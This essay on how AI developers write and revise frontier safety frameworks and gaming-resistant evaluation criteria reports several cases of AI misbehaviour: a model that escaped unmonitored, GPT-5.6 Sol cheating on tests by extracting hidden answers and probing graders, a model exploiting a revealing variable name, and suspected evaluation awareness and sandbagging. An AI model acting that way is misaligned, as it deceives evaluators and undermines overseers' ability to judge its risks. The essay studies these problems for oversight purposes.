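The missing response to Critical became a practical problem sixteen months later. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability in its unreleased model Astra. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

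On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and was holding back its largest planned frontier run. OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current framework, and that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training and deployment together. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the plan more bluntly, reporting that OpenAI was rewriting a document that dated mostly from 2023.

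Some new rules took effect immediately. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High. It estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what it uses to run the monitored models. If monitoring raises an alert of the highest priority and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is firmer than anything in the 2025 framework because it has a trigger and a time limit.

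OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, designated Astra as Critical under the April 2025 framework. OpenAI deserves some credit, because it had already announced a revision and could have moved the threshold first. But it had to work out the safeguards after the model had arrived, under pressure to release it, which is what fixing a consequence in advance is supposed to avoid.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gave the technical work to the company's preparedness team in 2023, but whether that team still exists is also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July, while OpenAI insists that it remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

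OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December 2026. The safety reviews it described in November concern procedure, like much of what it has announced since August. Altman and Brockman's proposal for common industry limits comes closer to specifying what developers should measure. InfoCom reports that they favour combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other evaluations. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own perplexity values, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them.

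### Google DeepMind's fixed baseline

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which had reached version 3.0 by 2025, measures its biology threshold against a fixed baseline, as OpenAI's does. Anthropic did the same in version 2.2 of its own framework, which compared a novice with full access to the model to a novice with the online resources of 2023, and gave both funding and up to a year. A fixed baseline determines only how the threshold is measured. Two of these three companies also wrote an exception tied to rivals, which affects what the developer must do after a model has crossed the threshold.

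### The revisions side by side

The table shows which parts of a criterion each revision changed. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and Anthropic's board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. That rule was in force when the company adopted version 3.0.

| Revision | Part changed | Direction | Nearest decision it affected | Stated reason | Approved by |
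|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, 15 Oct 2024 | What is measured, test procedure, consequence | Looser tests and a wider exception for rivals, but a stricter burden of proof | ASL-3 activation, seven months later | Fixed tests go out of date | Unclear |
| Anthropic 2.1, 31 Mar 2025 | What is measured | Mostly tighter | ASL-3 activation, within two months | Clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 | Unclear |
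| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Pass mark for security | Looser | ASL-3 activation, within 17 days | Insider theft adds little risk | Board |
| Anthropic 3.0, 24 Feb 2026 | What is measured, consequence | Looser, with more reporting | Ruling on Opus 4.6, two weeks earlier | Stopping alone doesn't help | Board |
| Anthropic 3.1, 2 Apr 2026 | What is measured | Clarified | Unclear | Readers found the wording ambiguous | Unclear |
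| Anthropic 3.2, 29 Apr 2026 | Test procedure (outside review) | Tighter | Unclear | None given | Unclear |
| Anthropic 3.3, 26 May 2026 | What is measured | Unclear | Unclear | Track the threat better | Unclear |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Consequence | Slightly tighter | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI second version, Apr 2025 | What is measured, consequence | Looser at Critical | Models near High in biology, two months later | Unclear | Unclear |
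| OpenAI revision announced 18 Aug 2026 | Test procedure, consequence during training | Tighter so far | Astra designated Critical, two weeks later | Old framework too narrow | Not yet published |

### Telling learning from retreat

A developer may revise its framework because it has learned something that changes its estimates, or it may retreat by accepting more risk. Suppose a safeguard delays a release by three months and the developer believes that it prevents 12 units of expected harm, or 4 for each month of delay. The developer has promised to use any safeguard that prevents at least 3 units a month. If new evidence shows that the safeguard prevents only 3 units in total, or 1 a month, the developer can drop it and still keep its promise. If the safeguard still prevents 12 units and the developer drops it anyway, it has retreated. A retreat can be the right decision, but the developer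 then has to defend the extra risk without new evidence that the safeguard is less effective.

Outsiders rarely see the estimates, so they have to judge a revision by other signs. It looks more like learning if the developer's reason for it concerns something about the danger, the tests or the safeguards that the developer did not know when it wrote the old text. It also looks more like learning if the new text protects against the same danger in another way.

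The timing of a revision is weaker evidence of a retreat than it seems. Suppose a company has four releases a year and makes 60% of its retreats in the two weeks before a release. Those weeks make up about 15% of the year, so about 15% of the revisions that come from learning fall in them by chance. A retreat is therefore about four times as likely to fall in those weeks as a revision that comes from learning. If one revision in five is a retreat overall, about half of the revisions made in those weeks are retreats. With monthly releases, the same periods cover 46% of the year, and only about a quarter of the revisions made in them are retreats. As developers release models more often, outsiders will learn less from a revision's date and depend more on the stated reasons.

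By these standards, Anthropic's move from fixed tests to an affirmative case in 2024 was mostly learning. The company had seen tests go out of date over the previous year, and the new burden of proof later led it to strengthen its safeguards when the evidence was unclear. The longer interval between tests is a more doubtful example, since the company could have hired more evaluators. Version 2.1 was also learning, because it added thresholds for dangers that the old text had covered less precisely. OpenAI's new monitoring rules are the clearest example, since an incident had exposed the gap and the company accepted a considerable burden to close it.

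Anthropic retreated when it widened the exception for rivals in version 2.0. It gave no evidence that the old exception was too narrow, and the new one allowed it to accept more risk in more situations. OpenAI also retreated when it replaced a halt at Critical with safeguards it had not yet specified. It could argue that a halt makes no sense if a developer can contain the model, but that argument would be more convincing if OpenAI had described the containment at the time.

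Three changes remain in dispute. One is the exclusion of insiders in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic justified it with a claim about the danger, but the claim wasn't new, and the change came just before the company had to meet the standard. It looks more like a small retreat than a result of learning.

Anthropic raised its threshold for AI research after finding that it could no longer tell with confidence whether a model matched an entry-level researcher. That finding justifies replacing the threshold, but not setting the new one so much higher. Anthropic could instead have dropped the threshold and required an affirmative case for every frontier model, which its sabotage reports already came close to providing. The Risk Reports preserve part of the protection, so defenders can fairly say the change reflects what Anthropic learned about measurement. But Anthropic also dropped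 its promise to reduce the risks to acceptable levels, and that was a retreat.

The most contested change is the end of Anthropic's general commitment to pause. Anthropic made that commitment for the case in which it could not build safeguards in time, so learning that it probably couldn't was no reason to drop it. But it had also learned that neither regulation nor similar restraint by competitors had followed, which reduces what pausing alone could achieve. On this account, the change was a retreat, made partly in response to new information. Williams and Freund can accept this description and still support the change, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. Critics who believed the promise can also accept it, but they object that Anthropic had told them the commitment would hold in exactly these circumstances.

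A company that revised its rules only because of what it had learned would sometimes find that they had been too lax. Anthropic did find this in 2024, when it added the threshold for AI research. The other major changes to these three clauses, up to February 2026, all gave Anthropic more room, while the smaller changes since then have mostly given it less. OpenAI's revision can't be classified until the company publishes it. The parts to check are its response to Critical and whether OpenAI states, before training the next such model, what safeguards that model must have.

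## Whether criteria can be written before the model exists

Anthropic replaced its fixed tests in 2024 because they kept going out of date, and Karnofsky later concluded that good binding commitments are harder to write than he had thought. Some would go further and say that nobody can write useful pass criteria for a model that does not exist yet. An engineer who specifies a pressure valve knows what the valve is for, and aviation's limit on catastrophic failures applies to aircraft in their intended use. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its dangers depend on the people and tools that work with it. Ziosi and colleagues describe a tension in existing standards, under which organisations set objectives early and then keep revising them. They ask when an organisation can be confident that it knows enough to set objectives at all for AI systems that change this quickly.

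The frameworks cover only a few severe harms, so a developer needs a criterion for each of them, not for everything its general-purpose model might do. The difficulty is in translating each harm into a test score.

### From a harm to a pass mark

The developer first chooses a harm to prevent and describes a threat scenario (who would cause the harm and how). It then works out which ability these people lack that a model could supply. It usually can't test that ability directly, so it picks a safe task as a proxy and sets a pass mark. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, covers each of these steps for the High threshold in biology.

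| Step | OpenAI's choice | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A severe attack with a known biological threat | The developer overlooks a different harm |
| Threat scenario | A novice tries to create the threat | The real attackers have some training |
| Capability | Laboratory skill, especially unwritten know-how and troubleshooting | Something else holds novices back, such as getting materials |
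| Proxy test | Four sets of questions about laboratory work | Good answers don't lead to success at the bench |
| Pass mark | About the score of a strong expert | The danger starts at a lower or higher score |

OpenAI calls its choice of capability a hypothesis. It calls the pass marks "indicative thresholds", and three of the four are the estimated score of an expert at the 80th percentile. That is a natural reference point, but it measures how well the model answers questions, not how much more likely an attack becomes. The expert samples are also small. With 12 people, the 80th percentile depends on two or three people's scores.

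| Test | Questions | Source of the mark | Mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 experts | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 19 experts | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten know-how | 60 | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 12 experts | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

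The result of the third test depends on how the testers score refusals. OpenAI trains its models to decline some questions about dangerous biology, so a refusal may hide knowledge. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 60, plus 16 refusals or evasions that OpenAI counts as correct, for a total of 54, above the mark of 48. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores. By that method Astra would get 38 out of 44, or 86%, and also pass the mark. If the testers instead credited Astra with four of the 16 unanswered questions, the number expected from guessing among four options, it would get 70% and fall short.

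OpenAI had already used its scoring rule in earlier system cards, so it didn't choose the rule to suit Astra. The rule also errs towards finding a danger. A developer can settle a scoring rule like this long before the model exists. But if it sets the threshold at 80% without deciding how to score refusals, the result can still depend on that later decision.

The marks for Critical biology are weaker. The scenario is an expert who wants to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI uses tests of biological design. It recently retired two of these tests and introduced three based on unpublished experiments. It set the new marks after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it describes setting each one as "difficult". In one test, the model predicts how mutations change the function of a human protein. The mark is 0.60, where 1 is a perfect prediction, and Astra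 scored 0.40.

The retired tests had faults of their own. In one, the model had to find which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some interim versions worked this out from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". The other test graded the model's DNA designs with another model's predictions, so a high score might have meant only that the model had learned to copy the grader's mistakes.

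### Sixteen employees and a saturated test

Anthropic had the opposite problem with its AI R&D-4 threshold, the full automation of an entry-level researcher's work, because its tests became too easy. Its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5 already included an internal staff survey alongside two suites of automated tests. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had "saturated most of our automated evaluations", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026). The model scored so high that those tests could no longer show it was below the threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

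METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of this survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met the threshold. But five had first chosen an answer above the lowest. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned that one of the five never directly answered the question.

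The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 1% would both have chosen it, so even a unanimous result would have been consistent with a wide range of risk. METR also objected to the survey's framing, because the title named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "we don't expect to see". Only employees whose answers implied more risk got follow-up messages. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

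Asking users how capable a model is may not work well. Staff estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. METR is sceptical that people judge such effects accurately because of its randomised trials with software developers.

METR still agreed that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, based on evaluation results and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field. This is better evidence than the survey, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also thought Anthropic was right to release the model. He thought its system for making such decisions had broken down, but considered every other developer's system worse.

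Anthropic could have fixed criteria for the survey beforehand. If it had decided that only first answers counted and that any answer above the lowest would put the model over the threshold, Opus 4.6 would have crossed it. If it had required a majority instead, the model would have stayed below by 11 votes to 5. Anthropic could have written either rule without knowing anything about Opus 4.6, and could also have adopted METR's suggestions of neutral wording, more respondents and an option for a chance below 1%. The survey was a poor test, but Anthropic also set no pass mark or rule for doubtful answers, and it removed the threshold two weeks later.

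### One model and three measurements

METR ran into a different problem in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, meaning how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests checked.

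If METR counts cheating as failure, which is its standard rule, Sol's time horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it discards the runs in which Sol cheated, it loses the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the estimate rises to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400. If it counts cheating as success, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks. The longest tasks take people about a day, so the two higher estimates extrapolate far beyond any task Sol attempted.

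Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 30 hours. Sol would be well below that limit under the standard rule and well above it under either alternative. The right way to score cheating depends on the danger. Someone worried about automated research has reason to count cheating as a failure, because a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the research. Someone worried that a model will break out of its restrictions should treat the cheating itself as a warning. A developer can decide how to score cheating when it writes the threat scenario.

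Choosing the scoring rule in advance would not have made the number reliable, however. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A careful test plan would also contain a condition for rejecting a result, such as a confidence interval that includes the limit. Sol's interval under the standard rule runs from 5 to 40 hours, so the test would have been inconclusive with a limit of 30 hours. If the plan treated an inconclusive result as crossing the limit, Sol would have needed the stronger safeguards. That would have been a false alarm if METR's judgment is correct.

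### A threshold written in words

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity had no pass mark, and the framework refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" without saying how many are enough. After a few days of internal tests in August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was at this level, and 25 days later it declared that Astra had reached it.

The automated tests contributed less to this finding than one might expect from their scores. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, and Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort setting. OpenAI thinks the model may have remembered old flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did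 much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. It broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts found that this version lacked some of the official release's protections and asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

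The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of its 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, and broke into browsers, phones and cloud databases through previously unknown flaws. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A developer that wanted to avoid the Critical designation could have argued from these results that Astra had not defeated "many" hardened systems. OpenAI designated Astra Critical, even though doing so had significant downsides for the company.

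OpenAI wrote this threshold sixteen months earlier and identified the right danger in a model that didn't exist yet. The threshold outlasted OpenAI's tests for the High level in cybersecurity, which the company has retired because models saturated them. The wording left too much to interpretation, but OpenAI could have made it tighter in 2025, for example by naming five widely used browsers and operating systems and setting the limit at a working attack, without human help, on the official releases of any two. The list would have needed little updating since.

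### Precaution as a fixed rule

Tests may show that a model is below a threshold, show that it is above, or be inconclusive. Under a precautionary designation, the developer treats an inconclusive result as if the model were above the threshold. The developer can write this fixed rule before anyone knows how to measure the danger precisely. The rule also gives the developer a reason to build better tests, since only convincing evidence of safety lets it avoid the safeguards.

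Anthropic applied the rule when it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It was unsure whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold because the model did much better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the key evaluations. Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 protections, but Anthropic started preparing them when it released that model because it expected one of the next models to need them. The deployment protections were narrowly focused, and Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

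Precaution costs more when the tests are poor, because they leave more models in doubt. Suppose a developer releases ten models a year, one of which would cause 50 units of harm without safeguards and none with them. The tests clear seven models and leave three in doubt, including the dangerous one. If the safeguards are ready and cost 1 unit per model, the developer spends 3 units to prevent 50 units of harm. If the tests saturate and can no longer clear any model, the developer spends 10 units, which is still less than the harm prevented. But if the safeguards aren't ready and each model in doubt must be halted at a cost of 12 units, the developer spends 36 units with good tests and 120 with saturated ones, which is more than the harm prevented. Developers can therefore afford precaution mainly where they have prepared the safeguards in advance.

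Users also bear some of the burden. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and expected more disruption at first than it ultimately intended. To decide what to fix first, defenders need demonstrations that flaws can be exploited. When security researchers ask for these demonstrations, Astra completes 2.4% of the tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% under a programme for vetted defenders. In biology, SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

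The rule also leaves the developer to decide what counts as ruling out a danger. When Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, it acted as though the model had. But when its automated tests could no longer clear Opus 4.6 on AI research, it accepted a staff survey as enough to clear it. A precautionary rule should therefore state what evidence clears a model, as well as what happens if that evidence is missing. In Anthropic's defence, it published the sabotage report it had promised and already had the necessary security, so in practice it met many of the threshold's requirements without declaring that the model had crossed it.

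### What developers have managed to specify

Anthropic's lapses under its 2023 policy show that criteria written early are more useful when they cover a developer's own conduct than when they depend on forecasts about models that do not yet exist. Anthropic could tell that it had missed its testing deadline by three days. But it could not tell whether its tests left the policy's sixfold buffer. It explained that its techniques could not give confident predictions about this.

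Most specifications that have worked resemble the deadline. For ASL-3, Anthropic committed to real-time classifiers, which block dangerous uses as they happen, and to stronger offline classifiers that search for jailbreaks afterwards. OpenAI's monitoring rules are similar, as are the alignment tests that Astra had to pass before internal use. For the public version, OpenAI tells outsiders which older programming interface the misalignment monitoring does not cover.

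Developers can also set standards for safeguards. The simplest is that known jailbreaks must no longer work, which OpenAI checks before release. It also had four private red-teaming organisations look for new jailbreaks, using a stated method for rating them. Testers first check whether a jailbreak gets the model to do more of what the policies forbid, then how much of its ability the model keeps. None of the four found a jailbreak that met the criteria.

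Acceptable error rates are harder to set in advance. Astra responded safely to 99.8% of OpenAI's own set of severe biology requests, but refused 82.9% of the requests in SecureBio's test. The two organisations chose different requests and had different ideas of what the model should refuse, so the figures do not contradict each other. But a developer that promised "at least 95%" without naming the test could report a pass or a failure, depending on which test it used. Attackers also adapt, which OpenAI allowed for in its tests of known jailbreak methods by taking half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training.

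These requirements are easier to write in advance because they concern what the developer does or builds, but that also limits them. A company can run every classifier it promised and still release a model whose abilities exceed what the classifiers can contain. It still needs some way to measure the model to know whether that has happened.

### Models or timing

To guard against hindsight, a developer only has to set the threshold before it sees the result, which it can do after the model exists. Much of the trouble with early criteria comes from fixing particular questions years ahead instead of a method for producing them. OpenAI's set of recently disclosed flaws follows such a method, since the company can build a new set for each model from the latest few months of flaws.

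The same approach works for AI research. OpenAI tested Astra on 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, which was below OpenAI's threshold for the High level in AI self-improvement. So seven months after Anthropic's tests had saturated, OpenAI still had an automated test that its model hadn't saturated. The two companies' thresholds differ, and OpenAI chose its own, so this doesn't show that Anthropic could have cleared Opus 4.6 in the same way. It does suggest that Anthropic lacked adequate tests partly because it hadn't built harder ones in time, which is easier to fix than a limit on what anyone can measure.

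Setting marks can still be difficult after capable models exist. OpenAI had such models to study when it set its new marks for Critical biology, but nobody knows how well a person who can predict the effects of mutations could design a pathogen. That uncertainty about how the proxy test relates to the harm remains whenever the developer writes the mark. A developer that writes it late also knows how its previous model scored, and can put the mark comfortably above anything it expects from the next one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30 on the protein test, where the mark was 0.60. The mark may be right, but people who did not know Sol's score would have been better placed to choose it.

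Cheating is the difficulty most specific to AI models, since a valve can't look for the answer key or recognise that it is being tested. METR notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so better tests would reduce the problem but not remove it. Cheating also affects holistic judgment, because executives who weigh all the evidence have to interpret the same unreliable scores. They can give more weight to other evidence, as METR did with Sol, whereas a fixed rule needs a precautionary clause for such cases. That clause will sometimes impose safeguards on a harmless model, and people using judgment will sometimes explain away a real warning.

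The timing can therefore differ for each step of the chain. Years before the model exists, a developer can choose the harm, the threat scenario, the minimum safeguards and the consequence of crossing a threshold. It has to choose them that early because strong security takes so long to build. Before training starts, it can settle how to produce test questions, how to treat refusals and cheating, and what rule to apply to doubtful results. It can leave the questions themselves and the exact marks until shortly before testing, as long as it writes them down before anyone has seen a score.

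## How fixed criteria are gamed

Writing a criterion down before anyone has seen a score stops a developer from choosing a pass mark that its model already meets, but the developer can still adjust the test, the model or the report of the result. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in the context of British monetary policy. Goodhart's law states that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control purposes". *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in English health care, explains that people change their conduct when they know their data will be used to control them.

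A model's score on questions about laboratory work may be a fair guide to how much it could help a novice make a weapon. Once a high score means a delayed release, the developer has a reason to want a low one, and the score becomes a worse guide. The developer can choose easy tests, put little effort into testing, tune its product to the test, or avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold that would delay release. The model itself can also behave differently when it recognises a test.

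Developers want their safeguards to score high, as car makers want their cars to do well in emissions tests, but they want their models to score low on tests of dangerous abilities. Lazy testing rarely makes a dirty car look clean, but it can easily make a capable model look harmless because a low score takes no effort.

### Easy tests and little effort

The invented developer described earlier must strengthen its safeguards if a model solves 30 of 50 intrusion tasks. Suppose the model has a one in five chance of solving each task on any attempt, independently of the others. With one attempt per task, it will solve about 10. With three attempts it will solve about 24, and with ten about 45, since the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%. A criminal can try ten times, but a developer that fixed the tasks and the pass mark without fixing the number of attempts can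 get either verdict from the same model.

Extra attempts use computing power and take time shortly before a launch, and a test with fewer attempts is also more likely to clear the model. This can happen unintentionally. Anthropic, for example, initially failed to let models reason step by step in some tests, which would have lowered their scores. An outsider who sees only a score can't tell how hard the testers tried, so a criterion also has to specify the number of attempts, the tools and the time.

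### Tuning the product to the test

Volkswagen tuned its diesel cars to an emissions test. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* describes about 590,000 cars of model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected the test and turned the emissions controls fully on only while it lasted. Volkswagen could write this software because it knew what the test looked like. The cars met the standards in the laboratory, but in normal driving they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard. The criterion was about as firm as a criterion can be, with a measured quantity, a set procedure, a numerical limit and a legal consequence. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains that every vehicle sold in the United States needs an EPA certificate that it meets emissions standards.

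An AI developer could game a safeguard test more mildly by training a model to refuse the requests in the test without training it to refuse similar ones. This would produce a gap like the one between GPT-6 Astra's results on OpenAI's own biology requests and on SecureBio's. Differences between the two sets of requests would also produce such a gap, so the gap alone is not evidence of anything improper.

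Models can also become tuned to a test by accident. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, in which a model reads a description of a fault and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and companies widely used it to report progress. OpenAI has since stopped reporting scores on it. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce, for certain problems, the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. Companies train their models on public code, so some of the answers were in the training data. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and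 the model recalled it from the software's release notes.

Other faults lowered the scores. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that had never seen the answers was unlikely to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that scored 90%, a model could have reached that mark mainly by recalling memorized answers.

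OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later in 2026 withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Automated review with a researcher's final check found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the leading model passed about 587 tasks. Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

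These failures matter for release decisions because OpenAI uses capability tests to apply its safety framework, and it warns that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases. A model that has memorised the answers looks more capable than it is, which would at worst cause a false alarm at a capability threshold. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look less capable and could hide a real danger. A developer that knows its test has both faults can also plausibly dismiss an alarming score as the result of memorisation.

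### Avoiding the declaration

A developer can test a model properly and still avoid declaring that it has crossed a threshold. English ambulance services faced a similar temptation. From 1996 they were expected to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening emergencies (Category A calls) within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. The government then made the target a key part of the star ratings it published for health service organisations, and a poor rating put managers at greater risk of losing their jobs. By the end of 2002–03 even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

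Some of this improvement existed only in the records. Inspectors found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to less than eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of responses declines unevenly as times get longer, but the corrected records had a spike at eight minutes. Bevan and Hood take this as a strong sign that staff had reclassified responses of between eight and nine minutes. A service that reached 700 of 1,000 calls in time could meet the target by altering only 50 records. The services also had some control over which calls counted, and the share of emergencies they logged as Category A ranged from under 10% to over 50%. The rules were also ambiguous about when timing began.

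The targets still seem to have done some good. By March 2003, almost no patient in England had reportedly waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. In the rest of the UK, which had no star ratings, the share of patients on waiting lists who had waited that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. The London School of Economics, where Bevan did much of this research, also reports that waiting times fell in England and rose in Wales. Nobody audited the English figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood can't say how much of the improvement was real. Critics of fixed criteria who cite the ambulance case should also explain why services without such strong targets reported worse results.

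An AI developer has less need to alter a number, because it usually decides what its own evidence means. Karnofsky felt pressure to find that models had not crossed the next thresholds, and Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited its incentive not to declare those thresholds crossed as one reason for rewriting its policy in 2026. Anthropic did not admit to acting on that incentive. But companies rarely admit to having such an incentive, and other developers whose thresholds have burdensome consequences share it.

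OpenAI has declared that models met its thresholds when it could have tried to avoid doing so. In November 2026 it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released to outsiders at that level. Mowshowitz gave it credit for admitting this rather than evading it. The declaration probably added little burden, because the model was also Critical for cybersecurity and already needed strong safeguards, and the release went ahead. Designating the earlier GPT-6 Astra as Critical had burdened the company more, and is better evidence that a developer will sometimes apply a threshold against its own interest.

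### When the model recognises the test

A language model can behave differently under test without anyone having decided that it should, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise the emissions test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as Mowshowitz quotes it, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising that it is being tested) than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had already written in its report on GPT-6 Astra that its alignment tests have "limitations introduced by evaluation awareness".

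When a model behaves differently under test, the error usually favours release. If it behaves well because it recognises a test, the developer becomes too confident about how it will behave elsewhere. If it performs below its ability on a test of dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging, the developer underestimates the danger. The cheating that METR saw in GPT-5.6 Sol could instead inflate a score, and METR was able to find it in the records of the runs.

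Nobody knows how far evaluation awareness has distorted any particular release decision. OpenAI's tests showed very little progress in biology between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognized that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. But Sequitur ran its own evaluation, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two outside experts thought the model was weak at devising threats. Ordinary differences between the tests could alone explain the disagreement.

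### How well the remedies work

Bevan and Hood recommend leaving people uncertain about what the assessors will measure. Drivers, for example, may know where the speed cameras are without knowing which ones are working or what speed sets them off. The assessors can publish their procedure in advance and the details afterwards. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from its audits and now favours tests that experts write privately. Secrecy works well against both deliberate and accidental tuning, but it does not prevent lazy testing. It is also of little use if the developer keeps the secret, since the developer is the one with a reason to tune. Outsiders also lose the chance to object to a bad test beforehand. A developer could partly address this by depositing the test with an outside body before training and publishing it after the release, unless the questions themselves are dangerous.

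Tests chosen by outsiders can reveal gaming. The official emissions test missed Volkswagen's software for years. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, regulators uncovered it after researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, raised questions in 2014 about the cars' emissions in actual use. Similarly, official figures for 2004–05 showed that English emergency departments saw 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been seen in that time.

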